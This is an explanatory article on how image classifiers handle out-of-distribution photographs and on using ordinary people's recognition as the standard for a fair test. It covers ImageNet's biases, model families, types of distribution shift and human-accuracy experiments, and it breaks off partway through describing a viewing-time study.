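# Out-of-distribution generalisation in image classifiers, judged by what ordinary people can recognise

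## Image classifiers and the data they learn from

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. An image classifier's task is to name the object in a photograph, which may be taken from an unusual angle, show the object in an odd place, or have other things crowded around it. Researchers often use human recognition to decide which of these photographs make a fair test. If a person without special training can still name the object, it is reasonable to expect a classifier to name it too.

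### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives out a score for each label on a list. Take a photograph of a coffee mug standing upright on a table. The program receives it as a grid of numbers, typically 224 pixels on each side with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers in all. Many layers of arithmetic reduce these to one raw score, z, for each label. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive shares that add up to one:

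p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the mug, the result might be 0.86 for "coffee mug", 0.09 for "cup" and 0.02 for "teapot", with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other labels. The label with the largest share is the classifier's answer. The formula doesn't guarantee that answers with a share of 0.86 are right 86% of the time, even though the shares look like probabilities. Because the shares always add up to one, this kind of classifier must pick a label from its list even when the picture shows none of the things listed.

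The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training determines their values. Developers run the program on a training set, a large collection of images with correct labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the score of the correct label. With so many parameters, a network can fit accidental patterns in its training images that don't hold for other images. Researchers call this overfitting, and they check for it by measuring accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images that were not used in training.

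Researchers usually collect images by a single method and hold some back as a test set, so the test images are new but similar in kind to the training images. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, distinguishes between generalising to new samples from the same population and generalising to new populations, where rare combinations of features appear. Rohlfs's example is a picture of a lion on a city block, which people recognise at once but some popular classifiers get wrong.

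Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise mugs from photographs of upright mugs on tables. A test set from the same source contains more photographs of this kind, and the classifier may identify nearly all of them correctly. It is then given a photograph of a mug seen from below in a crowded sink. The mug appears as a pale disc with a raised rim and a stub of a handle, a plate covers one side, and no table is visible. Most people would probably still recognise the mug. The high test score gives almost no indication of whether the classifier would, because the test set contained no pictures like this one.

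Classifiers are commonly scored on top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five highest-scoring choices. If the classifier's top three choices for the sink photograph were "bowl", "strainer" and "coffee mug", in that order, the result would count as a failure on top-1 and a success on top-5. Top-5 accuracy makes some allowance for pictures that contain several objects but have only one official label.

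### ImageNet and the habits of photographers

Most research on this question starts from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled web images. The relevant part is the subset used for an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. From 2012 this subset had 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers today mostly report accuracy on the validation images.

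The ImageNet team found candidate pictures by entering the name of each class and its synonyms into several image search engines, then repeating the searches in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform voted on whether each picture contained the object. The team gathered the validation and test images the same way and divided them at random, so the competition measured performance on familiar kinds of image by design.

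The winning top-5 error fell quickly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives it as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person makes about 5% errors on the same task, so the 2015 result was called "super-human". That comparison covers only the kind of photograph in ImageNet, and the person had prepared for the task.

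Some ImageNet labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate of disagreement in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, for which they relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 of the classes. In 9.6% of the images, the original label was not among those the new annotators chose. About 38% contained objects from more than one class, and 4% contained none. Part of the gap between the two results probably comes from the question each team asked, since checking whether one proposed label is acceptable is easier than choosing among a thousand, some of which overlap. The new labels also changed on review. When annotators looked again at the hardest images, they adopted or added an AI model's suggestion in about half of the cases. Differences of a point or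 two near the top of the ImageNet rankings are therefore weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

For out-of-distribution generalisation, the choice of photographs matters more than the labels. ImageNet's pictures come from the web, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues point out in *ObjectNet* that web photographs are images somebody wanted to share. People share pictures that show a chair well, and seldom post one of its underside or of the chair lying in a bathroom.

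Mezuman and Weiss measured this preference for certain viewpoints in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*. Earlier psychologists had asked people to rate photographs of twelve kinds of object from different angles, and found that one view of each kind consistently got the best ratings. Mezuman and Weiss downloaded Google Images results for the same twelve objects and sorted them by viewpoint. For eleven of the twelve, the most common view online was the one people had rated best, or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common view had come second in the ratings. They found similar preferred views in ImageNet, although nobody had told its workers to favour any angle.

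Photographs on the web differ from what people see in daily life. Adults usually look down on dogs, yet Mezuman and Weiss found that many of the favoured photographs of dogs are taken from the dog's own height. Similarly, people often see mugs from below when they wash up, but the shared photographs used to train a model may include very few such views.

Photographers also tend to put the object of interest in the middle of the frame, and *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that the standard test procedure takes advantage of this by cropping each image to its centre. Objects in the competition images are also large. Russakovsky and colleagues report that in the average class, one object fills 35.8% of the picture, compared with 24.1% in an older benchmark.

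For *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues recorded 200 household objects through a humanoid robot's cameras while a person moved and turned each one. Eleven of the twenty object categories were also in the ImageNet competition. On those eleven, four networks trained on ImageNet lost about 50 to 60% of their performance when tested on the robot's images instead of ImageNet's. In one test, the object was turned like the hand of a clock, with the same face always towards the camera, and errors occurred at regular intervals as the object left the vertical. Pasquale and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet, where mugs, for example, mostly stand on tables. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they present this part of the analysis as qualitative and the robot's images also differed from web photographs in other ways.

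### Four families of model

Convolutional networks dominated image classification through the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records where each one responds. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to local patterns and then to parts of objects. Because the same filter runs everywhere, a handle should produce the same response on the left of the picture as on the right. In practice this is less reliable, because the networks also discard positions between layers to save computation. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved images by one pixel and counted how often the top answer changed. In three widely used networks, it changed for 5 to 14% of ordinary crops and for 11 to 29% of pictures shrunk and set in a black frame. They attribute this to the networks learning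 to ignore such movements only in images that closely resemble the training images.

Vision transformers replace the sliding filters with self-attention. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches, turned every patch into a list of numbers with a tag for its position, and fed the sequence to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A 224-pixel image makes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Self-attention lets any patch influence any other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, but the network must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When trained only on ImageNet's competition images, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. After training on Google's in-house set of 303 million images, they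 overtook the convolutional networks, reaching 88.55% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

Contrastive image-text models differ in that they learn from images paired with text. They can use either kind of network to process the image. The best-known is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, which removed the need for hand labelling. CLIP has two encoders. One converts an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for text. Training takes 32,768 image-text pairs at a time and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector and away from those of the other texts. Later models of this type use more data. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*,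 trained theirs on 3.5 billion pairs.

Large vision-language models join an image encoder, often one of the CLIP type, to a large language model, which then answers questions about a picture. CLIP is also a vision-language model, but it can only measure how well a text fits an image. The larger models write their answers, which makes them awkward to score. Kisel and colleagues gave several of them the full list of 1,000 ImageNet names and asked them to choose one for each image. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, replied with a name that was not on the list for 5.3% of images, and the open model LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8%. The researchers replaced such answers with the listed name closest in meaning. Scores also depend heavily on the length of the list. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o picked the official label 99.6% of the time when it was listed with three random alternatives, and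 74.7% of the time when all 1,000 names were listed.

### Zero-shot use and fine-tuning

A conventional classifier has a fixed list of labels built into its last layer, whereas CLIP's user supplies the list. To sort pictures into ImageNet's classes, Radford and colleagues put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a coffee mug." and ran all 1,000 sentences through the text encoder. For each picture, they computed the cosine similarity between the image vector and every text vector, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. These similarities, multiplied by a constant that CLIP learns in training, replace the raw scores z in the softmax formula, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence has the highest similarity to the picture.

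This is zero-shot classification, in which the model sorts images into a dataset's classes without having trained on that dataset's labelled examples. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, matching the top-1 score of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million of ImageNet's training images. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean the machine or the bird), and careful phrasing, averaged over 80 different sentences, added almost five points. *TuringViT* (2026) lists zero-shot scores of 81.9 to 83.9% for more recent encoders. The term "zero-shot" can mislead, because CLIP has certainly processed pictures of mugs, many with the word "mug" beside them, but it has not trained on ImageNet's own set of labelled mugs.

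Kisel and colleagues compared models from all four families on the same images, scoring them once against the original labels and once against labels the team had corrected. Under the corrected labels, naming any object in the image counts as a right answer.

| Model | Family | ImageNet use | Top-1, original labels | Top-1, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Convolutional network | Trained on labels | 85.3% | 86.5% |
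| EVA-02 | Vision transformer | Trained on labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version tested) | Contrastive image-text model | Zero-shot | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | Large vision-language model | Zero-shot | 76.4% | 82.4% |

Correcting the labels helps the zero-shot models most and doesn't help EVA-02 at all. On single-object images where the old and new labels disagree, GPT-4o scores higher than EVA-02 (38% against 27%), reversing their order. Some of the advantage of training on ImageNet seems to come from learning how its annotators label things, which is of no use outside the dataset. GPT-4o is two years old, so its results are a poor guide to the large models of late 2026.

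Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on a smaller set of labelled images for a particular task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, replaced the last layer of their pre-trained transformer with a new one that had an output for each class in the new dataset, then continued training. Linear probing is a lighter alternative that trains only the new last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet with linear probing, several points above the zero-shot scores in *TuringViT*.

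Extra training can also recover much of the accuracy that classifiers lose when the pictures change. Pasquale and colleagues kept their ImageNet networks fixed and trained a new final classifier on the robot's images, using nine objects from each category and testing on the tenth. Accuracy rose to roughly 70 to 90%. But when they trained on only one kind of movement, such as turning the object or carrying it further away, the classifiers did well only on that kind. Similarly, a few hundred labelled photographs of crowded sinks might well teach a classifier to find mugs in them, but sinks would then be part of its training distribution, so another sink photograph would no longer test how it handles unfamiliar images.

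## What counts as a shifted input

A photograph of a mug in a crowded sink looks unlike the usual photographs of mugs on tables. So does a photograph of a fox, or one too dark to show anything, but neither of these last two is much use for testing how well a classifier recognises mugs. Researchers separate these cases by asking whether the images, the set of possible labels, or the rule connecting images to labels has changed between training and testing.

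### Covariate shift and its neighbours

Let X stand for an image and Y for its correct label. A collection of labelled images has a joint distribution, which is the product of two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) gives the frequency of each kind of image. P(Y | X) gives the probability of each label for a particular image, which amounts to the labelling rule. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and testing while P(Y | X) stays the same ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). Suppose a sink appears in one in ten thousand mug photographs in the training set and in half of those in the test set. That share is 5,000 times as large, but the correct label for these photographs is still "mug". *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) uses covariate shift to define one of two kinds of out-of-distribution image.

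The fox is an example of semantic shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. No label on the classifier's list is right for it, so the best response is to decline to label it. Much of the research on "out-of-distribution detection" is about programs that flag such inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that these programs should flag new classes but let covariate-shifted images through, because the classifier ought to handle those. The sink photograph therefore counts as in-distribution in that literature but out-of-distribution in the literature on generalisation, which often causes confusion.

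The labelling rule can also change, which researchers call concept shift. One team of annotators may count a tall cup without a handle as a mug while another does not, so P(Y | X) differs for the same picture. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they changed the correct answers but not the images, so a classifier could score lower without having become worse at recognising objects. Label shift is a change in how common each class is, such as more mugs and fewer teapots, and it is little help in judging whether a classifier can recognise either.

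*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, so an image can shift along both. Semantic shift changes the attributes that determine an image's category, such as a mug's hollow body and handle, while covariate shift changes attributes that can vary freely, such as the camera angle and the room. A photograph of a fox in a sink involves both, so if a mug classifier fails on it, it is hard to tell which shift caused the failure.

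A change of background is harder to classify. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts. A network learns to label green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel", then fails on cows on a sandy beach. For the image as a whole, this is covariate shift, since a cow on sand is still a cow. For the background alone, the labelling rule has changed, because beige no longer indicates a camel. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls this correlation shift, and uses the term diversity shift when the test images come from a region that training never covered. A mug in a flower bed may be an example of diversity shift. If nearly every object photographed beside a keyboard in training is a computer mouse, a mug beside a keyboard is a case of correlation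 shift.

Arjovsky adds that with unlimited data, a network that kept reducing its errors would learn to recognise cows by their shape, because shape predicts the label perfectly, whereas a green background might predict it 90% of the time. But real training sets are finite, and networks with more parameters than training images tend to use the background.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to the common definition that counts any difference between the training and test distributions as out-of-distribution. If half the mug handles in the training set point left and 60% do in the test set, the distributions differ, but the test is hardly any harder. Farquhar and Gal propose four narrower types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and ask researchers to state which shifts their work covers. They worry that people will mistake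 progress on one type for progress on all of them, when a classifier that works well on new viewpoints may still fail in fog.

### Who decides the right label

The condition that P(Y | X) stays the same is hard to apply to new kinds of images, because P(Y | X) is defined only for images that can occur. If the training distribution contains no mugs seen from below, it doesn't determine what label such an image should have, so the test distribution has no training value to match. Someone has to supply the label from outside the training data.

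A fair test needs evidence that the picture itself contains enough information to identify the object. Suppose someone photographs a mug in a sink, and the visible part is a pale disc that could just as well be the bottom of a bowl. The photographer knows it is a mug, but the classifier has only the picture. Given the picture alone, the probability of "mug" may be about one half, so a classifier that answers "bowl" has made no avoidable mistake. If people who see only the picture say "mug", that is evidence that the picture contains enough information. If they can't identify the object, the task may still be possible, because a machine may be able to use information that people miss.

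Arjovsky makes a more general point, that out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible without assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. He measures it by a classifier's worst result:

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over all environments e in a set E

Here f is the classifier, an environment is one distribution of labelled images, such as mugs in sinks or mugs in flower beds, and R_e(f) is the classifier's average error in that environment. If E includes mugs in pitch-dark cupboards, every classifier's worst result is hopeless, and the measure can't be used to tell good classifiers from bad ones. Arjovsky acknowledges that the hardest environments can dominate like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that low error in training never guarantees low error everywhere, and that theory can only make the necessary assumptions explicit. The human standard is one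 such assumption. It limits E to images in which ordinary people can still name the object, and takes the name they give as the label.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes the same idea as a safety requirement for engineers: changes to an image should not affect a vision system at least within the range where they do not affect people. One version of the requirement is that correct answers stay correct, and the other is that the system's answers stay the same. The researchers checked 13 pre-trained image classifiers this way and found gaps in reliability that existing methods had missed.

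### The two-part test

Under the non-expert human standard, a shifted image must meet two conditions. Images of its kind must be absent from the training distribution or rare in it (novelty), and most people without special training must still be able to name the object correctly from the image alone (recognition). The table applies both conditions to a classifier trained on upright mugs on tables.

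| Photograph | New to the classifier? | Would most people name it correctly? | Fair test of generalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upright mug on another table | No | Yes | No, it is an ordinary test image |
| A mug from below in a crowded sink, with part of its handle showing | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A mug on its side in a flower bed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The flat underside of a mug, filling the frame | Yes | Probably not | No |
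| A mug in a pitch-dark cupboard | Yes | No | No |
| The shards of a smashed mug | Yes | Unclear, since "mug" may no longer be correct | No |
| A mug whose maker the classifier has to name | Yes | No, except for collectors | No, it needs expert judges |

The entries about people are guesses until someone shows people the photographs. Novelty depends on the classifier's training data, so the second column would change for a model trained on different data, while the third would stay the same.

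The cupboard and the underside fail because the picture doesn't contain enough information. The shards fail because the object has changed, and people who can see clearly what is in the picture may still disagree about whether a broken mug is a mug. A classifier that answers "mug" for the shards might be right or wrong depending on who wrote the labels. The label can also be in doubt when the mug is intact. If a photographer moves the mug into the background and puts a teapot in front of it, "teapot" may be the better label.

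Whether a task needs expertise depends on how fine the labels are. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cat-versus-dog classifier and counts breeds missing from its training set as out-of-distribution. A photograph of one of these dog breeds meets both conditions, since almost anyone can see that the animal is a dog. If the task is to name the breed, the same photograph fails the recognition condition, because most people don't know the answer. Lay people therefore can't judge all of ImageNet's classes unless researchers merge its many dog breeds into a single "dog" label or leave them out.

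In some fields the same test needs experts as judges instead of ordinary people. A model that reads chest X-rays faces a covariate shift when it moves to a hospital with a different scanner, and somebody without medical training can't say whether the new images still show what a doctor would need to see. Radiologists can, but they are expensive. In their paper on *VisAlign*, a dataset for comparing classifiers with human perception, Lee, Kim and colleagues estimate that a similar project on chest X-rays would need at least 107 radiologists to keep the statistical error in the labels within 5%.

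### Why viewpoint, setting and clutter qualify

*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) defines object recognition as the ability to assign labels to objects over a range of "identity preserving transformations". These are changes in an object's position, size, pose or background that leave it the same object. This definition gives neuroscientists a reason to expect people to recognise objects from new viewpoints and in new surroundings.

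DiCarlo and colleagues argue that almost every encounter with an object is unique. Each time someone looks at the mug on their desk, its image falls on a different part of the retina, and the distance, angle, lighting and surrounding objects differ too. Without this variation, an engineer could store the pattern of light that each object produces and look it up. They regard that as a different and much easier problem, on which machines already far outperform human vision. The difficulty in the real world is to recognise thousands of different patterns as the same mug without also mistaking bowls for it.

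The responses of a group of neurons to one view of a mug form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As the mug turns, the point moves, and the points for all possible views form a surface. Bowls have their own surface. At the retina, the surfaces are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, so no flat boundary can separate mugs from bowls. The visual areas of the brain gradually flatten the surfaces and pull them apart, until a weighted sum of responses is enough to tell which object is present. The last layer of a typical image classifier also computes a weighted sum for each label. If the classifier was trained only on upright mugs, views from below may fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

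People recognise objects quickly. DiCarlo and colleagues cite experiments in which people respond to a single picture after about 350 milliseconds and monkeys after about 250. Some of that time is spent moving a hand, so the brain seems to need less than 200 milliseconds to process the image. People therefore don't seem to need long reasoning to recognise a mug in an odd position, at least when it is in the centre of their view.

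Changes of viewpoint, setting and clutter don't change what the object is, so the correct label stays the same, but people may not always be able to give it. DiCarlo and colleagues note that researchers have only partly measured the limits of human tolerance. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation* describes human perception as largely stable when the viewpoint changes, but finds that some kinds of variation make recognition harder than others, for both people and networks. The underside of the mug is an extreme case, because that view hides nearly everything that distinguishes a mug from a saucer. Heavy clutter can do the same by covering the handle. These shifts are still good ones to try first because they preserve the correct label, but the individual images need to be checked to see whether people can recognise the object.

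An image also doesn't meet the novelty condition just because it comes from the real world. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a simple model that imitates only an early stage of the brain's visual system and should have been poor at recognising objects. It beat the best recognition systems of the time on a standard test made of natural photographs. They concluded that uncontrolled "natural" images are a poor guide to progress, and designed another test to cover more real-world variation.

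### Images to classify, decline or hesitate over

The two-part test picks out images that a classifier ought to name. Lee and colleagues built VisAlign to cover the other cases as well. They chose ten classes that ordinary people know: tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. Two zoologists checked the list. Household objects were less suitable because the boundaries between categories are vague. Lee and colleagues point out that a dictionary definition of "automobile" could include trucks, and the line between mugs and cups is also unclear.

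The main test set has 900 images in eight categories, which fall into three groups.

| What the model should do | Kinds of image, with the zebra as an example |
|---|---|
| Classify | Ordinary photographs of zebras; zebras in unlikely places, such as crossing a road; photographs with slight noise designed to fool a classifier |
| Decline | Unrelated things, such as a truck; creatures that combine two animals, such as a zebra with an elephant's head; close relatives, such as a donkey; drawings and sculptures of zebras |
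| Classify or decline, depending on how people answer | Photographs of zebras after cropping, or after blur and other damage at ten strengths |

For the third group, Lee and colleagues asked 134 people about each image. Everyone could choose one of the ten mammals or an option meaning the picture showed none of them or was unrecognisable. The answers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 between different people and 0.91 between one person's answers to the same image (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In one of the scores, the model must classify an image if more than half of the people chose its original label. The cut-off is adjustable, but one half is a natural reading of "most people".

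Zebras in unlikely places are the category closest to a change of setting, and under both the two-part test and Lee and colleagues' rules, a model must classify them. Drawings of zebras also seem to meet both conditions of the test, because most people would call them zebras and they are new to a classifier trained only on photographs. But Lee and colleagues want models to decline drawings, because they restricted the classes to realistic images to avoid arguments about when an abstract shape counts as an elephant. This is more a decision about the labelling rule than a finding about human vision. Another team could reasonably decide the opposite, and the same model would then get a different score.

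They trained five kinds of network on ordinary photographs only, and compared each network's output with the human answers using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When people all agree on the label, the standard formula reduces to

h = √(1 − √q)

where q is the share that the network gives to that label. A vision transformer with the simplest rule for declining had an average distance of 0.26 on ordinary photographs and 0.56 on animals in unlikely places. For a single image, those distances correspond to shares of about 87% and 47% for the right label. DenseNet, a convolutional network, went from 0.09 to 0.26, or from about 98% to 87%. Both clearly did worse on the unusual settings. However, an image generator, Stable Diffusion, made the pictures of animals in unlikely places, so part of the loss may come from their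 artificial look. The networks also had only about 1,100 training images per class, which makes the results a weak guide to models trained on web data.

No network was good at both classifying ordinary photographs and declining to classify unrelated objects. With the simplest rule, Swin, another transformer, had a distance of 0.11 on ordinary photographs and 0.79 on unrelated objects. A rule that compared each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set reduced the distance on unrelated objects to 0.55 but raised it to 0.37 on ordinary photographs. A rule that makes a model more likely to decline unrelated objects can also make it more likely to decline objects it should classify.

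### Measuring the size of a shift

A slightly tilted mug is a smaller shift than a mug upside down in a sink, and there are two common ways to measure the difference. One is the distance from the training data. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer assigns the scores, and researchers measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* uses this distance to define near and far out-of-distribution images, and notes that the far ones are easier to detect. In *COOkeD*, near images show new classes but otherwise resemble the training images, and far images differ in other ways as well. Results on "near" images from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

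Feature distance also depends on the network that produces the features. A network that has learned to ignore viewpoint will place the mug in the sink close to the other mugs, so the shift will seem small, while a network that hasn't will place it far away. Feature distance is also harder to measure for models trained on web data, because it means comparing a test image with hundreds of millions of training images.

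The alternative is to measure how much harder the images are for people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people have no finite training set from which to measure a distance. They also wanted a common scale for different kinds of distortion, since there is no obvious way to compare a certain amount of blur with a certain amount of noise. They took existing data on how well people sorted distorted images into 16 categories. For each distortion at each strength, they converted the accuracy a of each participant into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 0% and 100%. The score is then

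Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

Suppose people's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The logits are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so the score is (1.10 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.7, which means people's performance has dropped by 3.7 times the normal spread between individuals. In the actual data, the undistorted images had a mean logit of 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.28. A fall from there to 75% is smaller but also gives about −3.7, because the participants differed less from one another than in the made-up case. If people guessed among the 16 categories, the score would be about −17.

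Xu and colleagues fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores and found that four fitted best. They named the resulting groups reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People do about as well on the reference group as on undistorted images, and their accuracy drops moderately on the near group. The far group is a more scattered transitional zone, partly because the data contain few conditions of that difficulty. On the extreme group people are at chance level. Xu and colleagues exclude this last group when they compare models with people, which in effect applies the recognition condition. It is less clear whether the far group meets that condition, since it includes images that many people get wrong.

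The two measures can disagree sharply. In 7 of the 65 distorted conditions, human accuracy did not differ significantly from the undistorted level. The seven included photographs turned 90 degrees in either direction, as well as sketches. With only four participants per condition, the experiment could easily have missed small losses, but the effect on people was evidently not large. Yet sketches and sideways pictures may differ greatly from the training data of a classifier trained on upright photographs. Images that are far from the training data but reduce human accuracy little fit the two-part test best, and identifying them requires both measures.

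Xu and colleagues also used their scale to compare how closely the errors of 31 models resembled people's. They averaged two measures, error consistency (how far two observers fail on the same images, beyond chance) and how often two observers who both fail choose the same wrong label. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. In the near group, vision-language models and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were. In the far group, vision-language models and vision transformers were about equally close to people, and both were closer than convolutional networks, whose error consistency fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, statistical comparisons and discussion support the order given here. No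 model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

It is unclear how much of this ranking is due to the type of network. All the convolutional networks had trained on ImageNet's competition images, while the vision-language models had learned from image-text pairs, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of training and design. They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers.

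The distortions used to test the models limit what the ranking shows about recognising an object in an unusual place, such as a mug in a sink. They include noise, blur, reduced contrast and rotation of the whole picture, but none changes the camera angle, the object's location or the things around it. The same formula could score models on photographs with those changes, if people's accuracy were known for both those photographs and ordinary ones, but the models might rank quite differently.

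## How ordinary people's recognition is measured

Human accuracy on a set of photographs depends on who looks at them, how long each picture stays on the screen, how the viewers answer and how researchers combine the answers. These choices can change the score by more than 20 percentage points, which is enough to put a classifier above human level in one experiment and below it in another.

### Who takes the test

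The best-known human figure for ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one well-practised person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the names of all 1,000 classes, each with 13 example photographs, and let the annotator choose up to five. They found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often missed the right class because they didn't know it was on the list, so they relied on two trained annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the larger sample and 5.8% on the smaller one, which was worse than the first annotator but much better than the second. A 2013 network with an error of 11.7% would already have counted as human-level if the second annotator's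 result had been the standard figure.

Most of the better annotator's errors had little to do with eyesight. About 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, 24% involved classes the annotator hadn't thought of, and 5% came from seeing too few examples to know how much a class can vary. None came from failing to make out a small or thin object, which caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors. Russakovsky and colleagues also judged people to be more robust to unusual viewpoints and largely hidden objects. The 5.1% error rate therefore understates how often an unpractised person would err with ImageNet's full list, and overstates how often people fail to recognise ordinary objects.

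*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with more people, gave them more training, and added a second set of photographs, ImageNetV2. Four of the same researchers had collected ImageNetV2 earlier, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The best models' top-1 accuracy was still 11 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, which makes the new set an example of a small, natural shift.

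The five labellers had all co-written the paper. They practised on 3,000 ImageNet images, with special drills on dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. Each then labelled 2,000 new images, half from each set, over 28 days. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, though some images took as long as 40 minutes. Because about a fifth of the images have more than one valid label, Shankar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if reviewers accepted it as a description of anything in the picture.

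| Labeller or model | All classes, ImageNet | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Object classes, ImageNet | Object classes, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A (lowest overall) | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller C (best on objects) | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| FixResNeXt (best model tested) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

The best model scored higher than two of the five people across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but lower than all five on the 590 classes of inanimate objects. With one image per class, Labeller C's 99.8% accuracy on objects amounts to about one mistake in 590 photographs, compared with roughly 64 for the model. All five people misidentified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study misidentified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

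The people's overall accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between the two sets, while the three models with published scores for both lost between 5 and 8 points. This is close to what the non-expert human standard is meant to identify, a change in the photographs that affects classifiers but not people. However, the labellers were far from ordinary viewers, and Shankar and colleagues leave open whether people with less training would be equally unaffected. Three of the five had also reviewed the test images while preparing the labels, although they then did not look at them for six months. The two who had never seen the images still beat the best model on both sets.

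Later tests mostly avoid the training problem by using everyday categories instead of dog breeds and other specialist classes. Almost everyone knows what a mug, a banana or an umbrella is, so when someone fails to name one in a photograph, the photograph is probably the reason. A test of new viewpoints and clutter needs to measure how the photograph affects recognition.

### Viewing time and the form of the answer

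In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (January 2026), researchers at the University of Plymouth varied both how long people saw each photograph and how they answered. The photographs came from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions and places.

In the first experiment, 25 people sorted 600 photographs into ten categories: plate, vase, basket, television, doormat, helmet, mug, drill, plunger and safety pin. Each photograph appeared twice, once for 50 milliseconds (ms) and once for 200 ms. A patch of pink noise then replaced it to stop the brain from continuing to process the image. The ten names stayed on the screen, and people took as long as they liked to press a key. The researchers chose 200 ms because signals probably travel mostly from the eye to higher visual areas during that time, with little feedback. The convolutional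 networks in the study also process an image in a single pass. The shorter time, 50 ms, is close to the limit of conscious perception.

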